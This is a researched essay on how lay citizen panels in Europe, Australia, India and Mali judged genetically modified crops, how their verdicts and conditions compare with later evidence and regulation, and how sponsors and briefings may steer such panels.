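The wording of the question helps explain why the panels agreed more than why they differed. All four had to judge a product that companies had already developed. The French parliamentary office had received a request to study everything "from knowledge about genes to their use" and narrowed it to GM organisms in agriculture and food. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* recounts that a Swiss panel had met a month before the French conference on the theme of "electricity and society". Panelists who start from a GM tomato rather than such a broad theme can only accept it, refuse it or attach conditions. Levidow argues that the European exercises on GM crops held governments to account for how they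 regulated the technology but not for the decision to pursue it. The Australian panel tried to get past this limit by asking for an independent assessment of the alternatives to GM organisms.

Chance could account for the whole split. If four in ten people in every country wanted a halt and organisers drew panels of 14 at random, about 15 percent of the panels would start with a majority in favour of a halt and about 12 percent with three supporters or fewer. Writing by consensus then makes the panels look further apart than they are. The Danish board's guidelines allow minority opinions only where members differ very widely, so three or four Danes could have wanted a halt without the report mentioning it. The French report did mention a halt, although only part of the panel supported one.

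Fourteen citizens met for one day in Wellington, New Zealand, in May 1999. The campaigning website ecoglobe's *Lay Forum on Genetically Engineered Foods* (1999) described their findings as a vote of no confidence in official food safety precautions, but the panel's written conclusions were more positive. According to ecoglobe's *Draft conclusions of the Lay Panel of 8 May 1999* (1999), the panelists explained that they had only "90 seconds" to write them, so they largely copied the conclusions of a 1996 forum. The two panels' conclusions therefore match almost perfectly only because the second panel ran out of time.

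The GM food panels therefore pass the fourth test on the general form of their verdict, which was acceptance with conditions. We don't know whether they would have agreed on a halt if they had all had the same laws and heard the same witnesses.

### More cautious than their governments

*Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics* (Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues, 2009) examined citizen panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. The researchers found that the panels' recommendations were "almost always" more precautionary than the outlook common among governing elites. To be precautionary is to want to hold back while a possible harm remains uncertain. They call the elites "Promethean", after Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity in Greek myth, because these elites trust technology to bring progress and to solve the problems it creates.

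Dryzek and colleagues think this difference comes from the positions people hold and would persist if other people held them. Ministers have to worry about growth, investors and trading partners, while panelists go home after the conference and won't be blamed for lost exports. In 1998, for example, the European Commission wanted French ministers to ratify several approvals, and the ministers feared that the United States would complain to the World Trade Organization. Dryzek and colleagues add that the difference can shrink where politicians believe in ecological modernisation, the idea that environmental protection and economic growth support each other. They give Denmark as an example.

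The explanation is plausible, but governing elites disagreed about GM crops. When European ministers voted in June 1996 on an insect-resistant GM maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, France voted in favour, 13 countries voted against, and one abstained. Most of those governments also wanted growth and trade, so their position as governing elites cannot by itself have made them enthusiastic about GM crops.

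The French government had also moved closer to public opinion before the panel met. Marris and Joly found that most of the panel's recommendations resembled measures that ministers had announced in November 1997, and that the conference mainly strengthened a policy already taking shape. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the MP who ran the conference, disagreed with the panel on only two points. He wanted regulators to consider some marker genes case by case, and he wanted any citizens' commission to be separate from the existing expert committee, whereas the panel wanted citizens to sit on that committee with the experts. In June 1999 France pressed the other European governments to suspend new approvals, and in effect it succeeded.

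A simpler explanation for the panels' caution is that they understood how much was still unknown. Adams and colleagues, in a briefing on uncertainty, argue that many ordinary people understand it thoroughly and are ahead of many scientists and policy advisers in seeing a need for precaution. The Australian panel accepted that gene technology might bring benefits, from longer shelf life to less world hunger, but called the potential hazards "largely unknown in the long term", according to The Sydney Morning Herald. This was reasonable in 1999, three years after the first large harvests of genetically modified crops.

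The panelists also had little to gain from GM crops. The main ones at the time resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers and seed companies more than consumers. The panelists would lose little by waiting, so they could prefer to wait without being unusually fearful.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the difference comes from people's positions, panels should be more cautious than governments about any technology with a lot of money invested in it. If it comes from uncertainty and a lack of benefits, panels should be more welcoming when a technology offers something they want, as the Danish panel of 1992 was towards cancer research on engineered animals. The case of GM food can't show which explanation is right, because it combined commercial pressure, uncertainty and few benefits for panel members.

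The choice of topics may also exaggerate the difference between panels and governments. Marris and Joly's account suggests that governments turn to lay panels mainly when they want to go ahead with a technology and the public objects. If so, researchers will find panels that are more cautious than governments. Governments have less reason to organise a panel on a technology the public already likes.

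### GM Nation?

Britain held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in 1994 and a much larger national debate, called GM Nation?, in 2003. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially, and it sponsored the debate on the advice of its biotechnology commission. A steering board at arm's length from ministers ran the debate on a budget of £500,000. Other groups reviewed the science and the economics, and critics found this division unhelpful because it treated people's social concerns as separate from the facts.

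The board wanted ordinary people to decide what the debate should be about. *Consulting citizens* (Lezaun and Soneryd, 2007) describes seven preparatory workshops that consultants held for people with no connection to the GM issue. Each workshop had 18 to 20 participants, and their concerns shaped the questions for the debate. Activists and others already involved had a separate workshop, which soon turned into open disagreement.

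Six regional events launched the public debate, and local groups then held their own meetings. The Open University's *The GM Nation? debate* puts the number of meetings at 400 to 700, and Goodin and Dryzek give about 675. Anyone could attend. The organisers supplied a booklet, a video that most groups ignored, and a feedback form, which people could also fill in online. The organisers received about 37,000 forms. Fifty-four percent of respondents did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

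The board knew that such meetings might attract mostly committed people, so it also recruited ten "narrow but deep" groups. Recruiters left out anyone with significant knowledge of the GM controversy or involvement in it. Each group met for a day, spent two weeks looking into the issue, and then met for a second day.

The government had also appointed independent evaluators. Just after the debate ended, they commissioned the polling company MORI to interview 1,363 people in their homes. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it, and 39 percent did neither. Another 11 percent did not know or had no recorded answer.

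### What the forms, the groups and the survey measured

The forms measured the opinions of people who cared enough to come to a meeting or visit the website. Even moderate self-selection can distort such a count. If 36 percent of the public opposed GM food, opponents would have supplied 54 percent of the forms by being only about twice as likely as everyone else to send one in. But rejecting GM crops under any circumstances is a stronger position than opposing GM food, so the 17 percent who told MORI that they "strongly" opposed it may be a closer match. They would have needed to be nearly six times as likely as everyone else to respond, which is still believable on an issue with active campaign groups.

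The people in the recruited groups had not been involved in the issue before, and most began without a fixed position. After some learning and discussion over the fortnight, they were more convinced of some benefits, especially in medicine, but more worried about the risks. They were also almost completely uncertain about the long-term effects on human health. They wanted to delay commercial growing of GM crops, whereas most people who filled in the forms wanted it never to happen.

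The organisers concluded that the more people engage with GM issues, the harder their attitudes become. This counts against the belief, common among scientists at the time, that people oppose GM food because they know too little about it. But the groups became more positive about medical uses, so the finding doesn't show that learning makes people hostile in general. The organisers also had no comparison group of people who didn't attend the meetings, so news coverage during the fortnight may have caused some of the change.

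The organisers then used the recruited groups to argue that the people at the open meetings were not an unrepresentative minority with different values. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. The organisers replied that the groups were mainly valuable for showing how opinions developed, and acknowledged that the recruited participants had more doubts. According to Goodin and Dryzek, the groups also gave their views on issues that had come up in the open meetings. The groups were not a fully independent check, because the self-selected participants at those meetings had influenced what they discussed.

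The survey measured public opinion without any organised learning. Only 19 percent of respondents felt well informed about GM food, and 56 percent had mixed feelings about it. This suggests that many of the 39 percent in the middle were torn between hopes and worries, though others surely had little interest. Respondents were more negative when asked to compare risks with benefits. Forty-two percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 20 percent thought the reverse.

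In *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), who had followed the debate from behind the scenes as its evaluators, blamed its flaws on shortages of time and money, political pressure, and a lack of expertise in designing such exercises. They thought it had failed to engage most people who were not already involved. Comparing the forms with the survey, they concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than GM Nation? had indicated. But Nick Pidgeon, who directed the evaluators' research consortium, says in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* that the survey broadly confirmed the debate's findings of widespread concern about risks and demand for independent regulation. Some 85 percent of respondents thought that too little was known about long-term health effects, and 79 percent wanted regulators separate from government.

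The survey figure is also an imperfect standard. When MORI asked the same question earlier that year, 56 percent were opposed in February and 46 percent in June. The fall of 20 points in the six months or so after February is too large to be sampling error, but the earlier polls were part of a different survey, so question order may explain some of it. The evaluators' conclusion still looks right, because people rejected GM crops permanently on 54 percent of the forms, while even in February only 30 percent of the public "strongly" opposed GM food.

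Using a survey to judge a deliberation raises another problem. If people become more cautious as they learn, a survey of people who have not learned much will understate how strongly they would oppose the technology after studying it. The recruited groups are a better guide to this, and they ended up wanting a delay. The forms therefore seem to have overstated both the public's opposition at the time and the opposition uninvolved people would have felt after a fortnight's study.

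Lezaun and Soneryd object to the organisers' preference for people without opinions. They compare such people to the "idiots" of ancient Greece, private individuals who took no part in public life, and find it odd that an exercise meant to widen participation should value them most. The French organisers had shared this preference. They recruited their panel through a marketing agency because they feared that newspaper advertisements would attract "submarines", people secretly sent by pressure groups. They also kept interest groups off the steering committee, and several environmental organisations then refused to take part.

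Lezaun and Soneryd have a point, because some people hold strong views on GM crops as a result of studying them. An organiser who excludes everyone with an opinion loses that knowledge along with the bias. But if the organiser includes such people through open meetings, no one can tell whose opinion the result represents. A consensus conference can avoid some of this problem by inviting committed people as witnesses and leaving the verdict to uncommitted people. This works only if the committed people agree to come, and in France some did not.

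The British government answered GM Nation? by keeping its existing policy of judging crops case by case. It also promised mandatory labels and steps to let GM and conventional crops coexist. Goodin and Dryzek call this response stubborn but count the debate as a partial success, because supporters of GM crops within the government had wanted a public endorsement and did not get one.

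## How the verdicts on genetically modified crops look after decades of use

Most technologies that lay panels have judged either never reached the market or are still too new for the verdicts to be checked. But farmers have grown GM crops on a large scale since 1996, and by 2019 these crops covered about 190 million hectares in 29 countries, according to the International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications, which promotes them. We can therefore apply the sixth test and ask whether the panels' verdicts hold up now that people have lived with the technology.

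### Predictions, values and conditions

Experience can test the panels' predictions but not their value judgments. The Danish panel of 1999 made a prediction when it said that farmers would struggle to set aside refuges on small fields, and a value judgment when it objected to a few companies controlling the food supply. The demand for five-year patents was a condition, which may work well or badly if a government adopts it but isn't true or false.

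Conditions usually rely on predictions. A damage fund is worth having only if damage is reasonably likely and victims would otherwise struggle to get compensation.

Many of the panels' best-known statements were not predictions. The Australian panel called the long-term hazards "largely unknown", which was true in 1999 whatever researchers found later. A panelist who saw a one-in-twenty chance of serious harm might have wanted labels and a strong regulator in case it happened. That panelist would still have thought serious harm unlikely, so thirty harmless years would not prove them wrong.

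### Health

Researchers have not found that eating GM food harms people. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier than conventional ones. The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they had eaten little. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies that suggested GM food was a cause. Many other things affect these diseases, so the comparison could easily have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

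GM maize may be safer than non-GM maize in one respect. Pellegrino and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits*, combined 21 years of field data and found about 29 percent less mycotoxin in GM maize. Mycotoxins are poisons from moulds, which often enter a cob where insects have damaged it.

As far as anyone can tell, a panelist who expected GM food to make people ill was wrong. But the Danish panel had written only that it was hard to say whether GM food was riskier than other new foods. That fairly described the evidence at the time.

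### Weeds, insects and stray genes

The panels' concerns about farming have held up better. Herbicide-tolerant crops let a farmer spray a whole field with the weedkiller glyphosate without killing the crop. If farmers rely on glyphosate year after year, the few weeds that survive it multiply. More than 50 weed species now have glyphosate-resistant populations, though some of these populations arose where nobody grew GM crops. The National Academies called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

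The effect on spraying depends on the crop. Perry and colleagues (2016), in *Genetically engineered crops and pesticide use in U.S. maize and soybeans*, used farm records from 1998 to 2011. Farmers growing herbicide-tolerant soya used 28 percent more herbicide than other soya growers, and the gap widened over time. Farmers growing herbicide-tolerant maize used about 1 percent less herbicide than other maize growers, and those growing insect-resistant maize used 11 percent less insecticide. The Danish panel's insistence on assessing each product separately looks sensible, since an average for all GM crops would hide these differences.

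The panel's prediction about refuges also did well. Insect-resistant crops contain a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant poisonous to certain pests. In *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops*, Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière (2023) examined 73 cases of monitored pest responses to Bt toxins. In 26 of them, the pest had become resistant enough to make the crop less effective. One of the worst failures involved the pink bollworm in India, where cotton farms are small and few farmers planted the required refuges. This was the difficulty the panel had described, although it occurred outside Denmark.

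Genes have also spread from GM crops to wild relatives, but the National Academies found no case in which this had harmed the environment. The damage has mostly been commercial. In 2006 traces of an experimental GM rice turned up in American long-grain rice, export markets closed, and prices fell. Bayer, the company responsible, agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. The Danish panel had wanted a damage fund because it would often be hard to prove which company was to blame. In this case the company could be identified from the inserted gene, but farmers still waited five years for a settlement.

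### Who gained

The Danish panel had asked how to keep a few companies from controlling the supply and price of GM food. In the United States, two companies, Bayer and Corteva, supplied the seed for 72 percent of the maize area and 66 percent of the soya area in 2018 to 2020, according to *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023). GM technology was only one cause of this concentration, since seed and pesticide companies had other reasons to merge. But patented genes gave large companies a strong reason to buy smaller firms that owned good plant varieties.

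Many farmers gained too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent, raised farmers' profits by 68 percent, and cut chemical pesticide use by 37 percent. Yields and profits rose more in developing countries. But the gains don't always last. *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India* (Kranthi and Stone, 2020) found that Indian cotton farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived, partly because of resistant pests.

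Burkina Faso abandoned its Bt cotton even though the crop still worked against pests. The country introduced it commercially in 2008, after Monsanto had bred its insect-resistance genes into local varieties. *Burkina Faso's reversal on genetically modified cotton and the implications for Africa* (Dowd-Uribe and Schnurr, 2016) reports that yields rose by about 22 percent, and that the average household growing Bt cotton made about 50 percent more profit than one growing the conventional crop. But the new plants produced shorter fibres, and a smaller share of each harvest was usable lint. Burkina Faso had a reputation for high-quality cotton, so its cotton companies lost money when they sold the crop abroad. The companies began phasing out Bt cotton in 2015 and sought compensation from Monsanto.

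The project would have looked like a success to anyone who asked only about insect resistance or farmers' incomes. The 1999 panels' published recommendations didn't mention fibre length, and there was no obvious reason for them to. A general condition such as a time limit could still have helped, because setting one doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. Under the Danish panel's seven-year limit, for instance, Burkina Faso would have had to review a 2008 approval in 2015, when the companies began to withdraw the crop anyway.

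### Which conditions governments adopted

Governments later adopted several measures that resemble the panels' conditions, though often in a weaker form.

| Condition | Panel | What governments or companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator that considers more than science | Australia | A national regulator opened in 2001, but may not weigh social or economic effects |
| Approvals that expire | Denmark: seven years | The EU set a limit of ten years, with renewal possible |
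| Labels even where no trace remains | Denmark | The EU has required them on GM food since 2004 |
| Fund for damage | Denmark | A Danish law of 2004 made GM growers pay into a fund for neighbours whose crops lost value |
| Five-year patents | Denmark | No government adopted this; patents normally last 20 years |
| No commercial "traitor" genes | Denmark | Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and no company has sold them since |

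The resemblance doesn't show that the panels caused any of this, because campaigners, shoppers and ministers wanted many of the same things. Ankeny (2016), in *Inviting Everyone to the Table*, notes that organisers often failed to connect consensus conferences to a specific policy decision, so nobody could document a direct influence. Ankeny also describes what the Australian panel lost when parliament excluded social and economic effects from the regulator's remit. People who worry about GM crops are often concerned about patents, profits, tampering with nature and risks to poorer countries all at once, and many feel unheard when an official consultation can consider only some of these.

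Gene editing has reopened the question of labels. In June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with certain new genomic techniques, which change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point or add genes from plants it could breed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most GMO rules, but they must be listed in a public database and their seed bags must be labelled. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation, full traceability and labels. Member states may ban farmers from growing Category 2 plants.

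Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide can't enter category 1, so the EU kept the stricter rules for the two traits that dominated GM farming from the start. It also banned both categories from organic production. Applicants for category 1 status must declare relevant patents. The EU will also set up a voluntary code on fair licensing and study how patents affect breeders. These measures partly address the Danish panel's concern about monopolies, but they don't shorten patents. The new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then these plants remain under the existing GMO law.

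Category 1 clearly departs from the full labelling that the Danish panel wanted and from the Australian panel's rejection of "substantial equivalence". Under the new rules a farmer will know that a seed is gene-edited, but a shopper may not. However, the panels did not judge gene editing, because researchers developed it for plants more than a decade later. A new panel might accept small edits more readily than genes added from a bacterium.

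England has gone further with its 2023 law on "precision-bred" organisms, which covers gene-edited plants and animals that could have arisen through traditional breeding. The detailed regulations for plants took effect in November 2025 and require no labels on food or animal feed. Few products have used the new rules so far. In May 2026, the Genetic Literacy Project found one marketing notice and four notices for field releases on the public register.

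On 4 June 2026 the High Court ruled that the government had made these regulations unlawfully. Osborne Clarke's *English High Court finds government acted unlawfully in introducing regulations* (2026) explains that officials wrongly told the minister he could require labels only on seeds. The 2023 law also let him require them on food and feed, and the judge thought the minister might well have looked into other options if he had known this. A panel has much the same problem when its briefing leaves out an option.

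According to court papers described in *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, on the campaigning website GMWatch, a new minister decided on 23 June to keep the no-label policy. The campaigners who had won the first case then brought a second. Case (2026), in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*, reported that the first case was due back in the High Court in November for a decision on what should happen to the regulations. A new trade agreement with the EU adds to the uncertainty. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, writes that England can keep its system until 2028, when the stricter EU rules begin to apply, but its future after that is unclear.

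### The cost of caution

Supporters of GM crops object that precaution also harms people. Their usual example is Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in about a decade because of the delay. Even a fraction of that loss would be serious, though the estimate optimistically assumes that India could have introduced the rice in 2002, three years before scientists published a version with much more beta-carotene.

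The panels asked for conditions much more often than bans, but a condition that takes ten years to meet delays a crop as long as a ten-year ban. The halt that the Australian panel wanted might have lasted about three years, since the regulator it wanted to wait for opened in June 2001 and the labelling rules took effect that December. After the regulator approved GM canola in 2003, several state governments banned it because they feared losing export markets. New South Wales and Victoria kept their bans until 2008, so elected politicians delayed the crop for longer than the panel's conditions probably would have.

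The objection is stronger when it concerns who sat on the panels. Waiting did little harm to Danes and Australians with plenty to eat, but it could seriously harm a child who needed vitamin A. The Danish panel wanted poorer countries to have free use of the technology, but it had no members from those countries. Still, people who stand to gain from a crop won't necessarily favour it. Farmers on a jury in Mali, which borders Burkina Faso, voted against GM crops in 2006.

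### Whether public doubts call for a panel

Some philosophers question whether governments needed special panels on GM crops. They dispute the assumption, common among advocates of participation, that elections and ordinary public debate are not enough to legitimize a decision about a technology many citizens distrust. They argue that the main theories of legitimacy don't support it. On one such theory, a policy is legitimate if people would accept it when fully informed and rational. Doubts based on mistakes about safety would then not count against the policy, however many people shared them.

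John Rawls proposed a different standard, that laws need reasons all reasonable citizens could share. The belief that GM crops are unnatural probably doesn't meet it. The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier would let citizens resist a coercive law because of religious or other personal beliefs, such as this one. But that applies only if allowing GM crops coerces people who object to them, which a panel's vote can't establish. Other theories hold that fair procedures make a decision legitimate. Elections and parliaments already provide fair procedures for decisions about taxes and schools, so advocates of panels need to explain why GM crops are different. They could argue that the ordinary debate excluded some people, but European opponents of GM crops had plenty of chances to speak.

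This is a good argument against the idea that public distrust automatically creates a duty to hold a panel. It applies less well to what the panels wrote, because their main demands concerned labels, liability, monopolies and independent regulation. People can support all of these without believing that GM crops are unnatural or dangerous to eat.

The argument also leaves open whether panels help governments make better decisions, which is a separate reason to hold them. The record on GM crops gives this reason some support. The Danish panel identified the problems with refuges and corporate control early, and it proposed expiry dates that would have been useful even for failures it did not foresee. A government could have learned of most of these problems from specialists, though the official approval process would not have prompted it to ask about corporate control.

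## Sponsors, witnesses and briefings in Germany, Britain, India and Mali

The panels on GM food would deserve little credit for spotting problems early if their organisers had steered them to those conclusions. Critics usually suspect governments and companies, who often pay for the panels, of steering them. But campaigners also organise panels and have just as much reason to want a particular answer.

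### A German assessment without alternatives

In 1991 and 1992 the Berlin Science Centre ran an assessment of crops engineered to survive herbicides. The 50 or so participants included supporters and opponents of the crops, regulators, farming associations and consumer groups. They were not a lay panel, and they knew enough to notice what the organisers had left out.

*Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (Levidow, 2007) gives a detailed account and sides with the critics. A federal ministry that was strongly promoting biotechnology paid for the assessment. The organisers wanted participants to test each side's claims about the crops' consequences, and refused when environmental groups also wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. Wolfgang van den Daele, who coordinated the assessment, called it "technology-induced" and not "problem-induced". It started with a product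 and examined what that product would do, whereas the environmental groups wanted to start with weeds and consider what farmers should do about them.

The verdict on a technology can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a farmer sprays a field three times a year with a harsh herbicide. A resistant crop that needs one spraying with a milder herbicide is clearly an improvement on that, but it may be no better than rotating crops and hoeing between the rows. Bernhard Gill, a social scientist who attended, argued that critics in such an exercise have to attack a technology for meeting needs that it may itself have created.

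The burden of proof was also uneven, as van den Daele acknowledged. Critics had to show a relevant risk before the state had grounds for a ban, but supporters did not have to show a benefit for regulators to approve the crops. Researchers had done little work on the risks by then, which made the critics' task harder. The environmental groups also had to comment on long expert reports in their own time, and one of their experts complained that the organisers had managed to "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people". The groups withdrew before the assessment reported its conclusions, which gave them more time for public protest and protected their standing with their own members.

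Van den Daele replied that the groups could not present their position as scientific and then refuse to let science judge it. Years later he added that he had doubted that the crops had either special risks or special benefits. He thought the groups had argued about risk because they found it hard to say openly that they wanted political reform. According to Gill, some participants had thought they were joining something like a parliament, and van den Daele described the process as a science court only afterwards.

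Later experience partly supports both sides. Weeds can become resistant without genetic engineering if farmers rely too heavily on one herbicide, so van den Daele had good reason to doubt that the crops carried a special kind of risk. But the discussion in Berlin had stressed the hope that farmers would spray less, and experience with soya in America did not bear this out. The discussion checked claims about the crops carefully but left out the question of what happens when farmers use the same chemical every year. A comparison of weed-control methods would have been more likely to raise it.

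### A museum, a research council and Greenpeace

Staff at London's Science Museum proposed the British consensus conference of 1994. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, which funds research in the field, paid for it after some hesitation. The council agreed partly because the conference would focus on GM crops, which seemed "the least contentious" area of biotechnology and a much safer topic than GM animals. The council wanted to improve public understanding of biotechnology, and Levidow thinks it expected public support to follow.

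The organisers drew up a list of experts, and two members of the steering committee tried and failed to keep campaigners they considered extreme off it. Times Higher Education reported that the panel spent three days discussing its seven questions with experts. They included Ed Dart of the seed company Zeneca, the biologist John Beringer from the committee that controlled releases of GM organisms, and a committed opponent, Sue Mayer of Greenpeace.

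Inviting an opponent does not guarantee equal treatment. Derrick Purdue, a researcher whose account Levidow draws on, found that the chairman tended to let supporters of biotechnology speak as experts on almost any aspect of it, while campaigners had to prove they knew the subject. Purdue also reports that the organisers told the panel to write a single report with no minority views. Among themselves, the panelists had asked who was "in control" of biotechnology and who set the priorities for research. Their report narrowed these concerns to safety controls and patents.

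The panel concluded that biotechnology could change the world, and that society would have to change its economic and social structures to get the benefits and limit the risks. It said British regulation was among the strictest but could be improved. It wanted compulsory labels on GM food and opposed any extension of patent rights, which put it at odds with the government. The organisers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology its "qualified support". The Genetics Forum, a campaign group, published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel disagreed with government policy.

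This looks like a weak case of engineered consent. A research council that only wanted approval would not have chosen a report against wider patents, and the panel's conditions resemble those that citizens in other countries attached to GM food later in the decade. The organisers probably narrowed the report, mainly by ruling out minority views. Interests on the sponsors' side also differed. Industry and some ministries were pressing for looser rules on GM crops at the time, while officials in the environment ministry found the panel's report useful for defending the existing rules.

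### Prajateerpu

The government of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, published a plan in 1999 called Vision 2020, which promised to end poverty in the state within about twenty years. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) funded parts of the plan. About 60 percent of DFID's aid to India went to the state, according to Pimbert and Wakeford in *An introduction to Prajateerpu*. Critics feared that the plan's large mechanised farms would drive smallholders off their land.

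In 2001 some of these critics organised a citizens' jury called Prajateerpu, Telugu for "people's verdict". Kuruganti, who was one of its facilitators, and Pimbert and Wakeford, who wrote its report, describe how it worked in *The people's vision*. Of the 19 jurors, most were women who farmed small plots, and all but one came from the lowest castes or from indigenous groups. Over four days they questioned 13 witnesses, including state officials and a representative of the biotechnology company Syngenta.

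The jurors also watched films of three possible futures, which India Together lists as Vision 2020, organic farming for export, and local food systems. They could combine parts of each. The organisers avoided the main fault of the German assessment by letting the jurors compare GM crops with other ways of farming. *Prajateerpu* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002) reports that the jurors rejected GM crops, mechanisation, contract farming and merging small farms into large ones. They wanted self-reliance and community control over resources.

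One of the jurors helped launch the report at the British Parliament in March 2002. The report also criticised DFID's efforts to consult poor people, and DFID officials complained to the two British research institutes where Pimbert and Wakeford worked. The institutes suspended one of them and disciplined the other, and one institute withdrew the report. After protests in India, threats of union action and pressure from board members, the institutes reversed all these decisions, and one director apologised.

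DFID India's *Reflections on the e-forum and Prajateerpu report* (2003) mainly defended the ministry's policies. It denied that the ministry wholly endorsed highly industrialised farming and gave examples of projects that had helped poor people. The more detailed charges of bias came from development researchers and the directors of the two institutes, Keith Bezanson and Nigel Cross. *Contributions on issues of representation in citizen juries and similar participatory approaches* (Stirling, Gaventa and colleagues, 2003) printed these charges alongside replies from the jury's defenders.

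Bezanson and Cross objected that the organisers had found the jurors through a list supplied by local non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which tend to oppose modern industrial farming. They thought it legitimate to seek out farmers with these views, but said the report should have stated the bias. The Peruvian development specialist Francisco Sagasti noticed a tension in the selection criteria. Jurors were supposed to be articulate and to have no close ties to NGOs or political parties, but articulate farmers have usually dealt with one or the other.

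Recruitment of this kind can settle a verdict before the jurors hear any witnesses. Suppose half the small farmers in Andhra Pradesh opposed Vision 2020, but four in five of those known to the NGOs did. A jury of 19 drawn at random from all small farmers would include at least 13 opponents about 8 percent of the time, compared with about 93 percent if the organisers drew from the NGOs' contacts. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the source of the list matters.

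The films drew criticism too. Scoones and Thompson (2003) report in *Participatory processes for policy change* that Bezanson and Cross thought the jurors had only one possible choice among the three futures. L. David Brown of Harvard replied that small farmers were bound to dislike a plan that threatened their hold on the land, and that a film hiding the threat for the sake of balance would also have misled them. Brown is right. A plan can lose by a wide margin because it is bad for the people judging it.

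Priya Deshingkar and Craig Johnson had a better objection, that a future was missing. In a year of fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh, they had found that many poor people wanted to leave farming but lacked the skills and money to do so. None of the three films seems to have centred on better jobs outside agriculture. Deshingkar and Johnson also said that newspapers and NGOs had passed over what the jurors said about debt, corruption and access to markets. The press coverage gave the impression that the jury was mainly about GM crops.

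The organisers answered that the jurors had built their own vision rather than just picking one of the films. They also said that much of the critics' funding came from DFID and that the critics had not watched the public video archive. These are fair points, but the organisers were not neutral either. Kuruganti and colleagues call the jury a minor skirmish in a struggle "between oppressed peoples and those who subjugate them".

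John Gaventa, who defended the jury, wondered whether anyone would have questioned its methods if the jurors had supported the government's plan. Probably fewer people would have, but campaigners would then have asked who had chosen the jurors and made the films. Both sides' motives were open to suspicion, but that doesn't tell us whether the methods were sound. The jury is good evidence that a group of poor smallholders, offered these three futures, strongly preferred to keep control of their land, but much weaker evidence of what the state's rural poor in general would choose.

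### Cotton farmers in Mali

In January 2006 about 45 farmers met for five days in Sikasso, Mali's main cotton region, to consider GM crops. Cotton was the obvious candidate because companies already sold insect-resistant varieties elsewhere. The farmers questioned witnesses from several countries and rejected GM crops, including cotton. They asked public researchers to work on local seeds and traditional farming instead. The regional assembly hosted the jury, and Pimbert's institute, the International Institute for Environment and Development, helped organise it.

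The institute had also put farmers from the Indian and Malian juries in touch with each other. The two verdicts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the organisers had nothing in common.

The Malian farmers had an advantage over most lay panelists because they knew cotton farming. They could judge from experience what buying new seed every year would mean, which made them more like Cumbria's sheep farmers than Danish panelists. But they could not judge from growing ordinary cotton how Bt cotton would perform. By refusing it, they may have avoided the trouble with fibre quality that Burkina Faso had, but they may also have given up several years of higher profits like those farmers made there.

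In all four exercises the result leaned towards the organisers' or funders' views. The German assessment treated the crops' risks as ordinary and manageable, the British panel gave conditional support, and the Indian and Malian juries refused. Engineered consent would produce this pattern, but so would honest panels made up of different people, because smallholders who might lose their land have more to fear from industrial farming than British shoppers do. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to vary the briefing or the witnesses while keeping the type of panel the same.

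### How much briefings and witnesses change a verdict

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer came close to measuring this on the Australian jury that considered the road through the Daintree rainforest. For *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), they recorded the 12 jurors' views before the jury met, after the information phase, and after group deliberation. In the information phase, the jurors visited the road, read briefing material and heard witnesses. Most of the change in their views came in this phase, before formal group discussion began.

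If this is typical, the people who choose the booklet and the witnesses have more influence than the facilitator, as would an AI system that wrote the briefing. But there were only 12 jurors and no comparison group. The jurors had also questioned witnesses and talked to each other during the information phase. Some may have thought harder about what they heard because they knew they would soon have to defend their opinions to the others.

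A larger experiment points partly the other way. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), studied a deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut, on two local issues. One was whether to expand the airport, which people had argued about for years. The other was whether towns should share tax revenue, which few had thought about. The organisers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss revenue sharing first. Halfway through, each group had discussed only one issue, so each served as a comparison for the other. Discussion barely changed opinions on the airport but had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing.

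Most people have no settled opinion on an unfamiliar technology, which makes it more like revenue sharing than the airport. Discussion may therefore matter more for technology panels than the Daintree jury suggests. But the New Haven discussion sessions included questions to experts, so the witnesses may have caused part of the sessions' effect.

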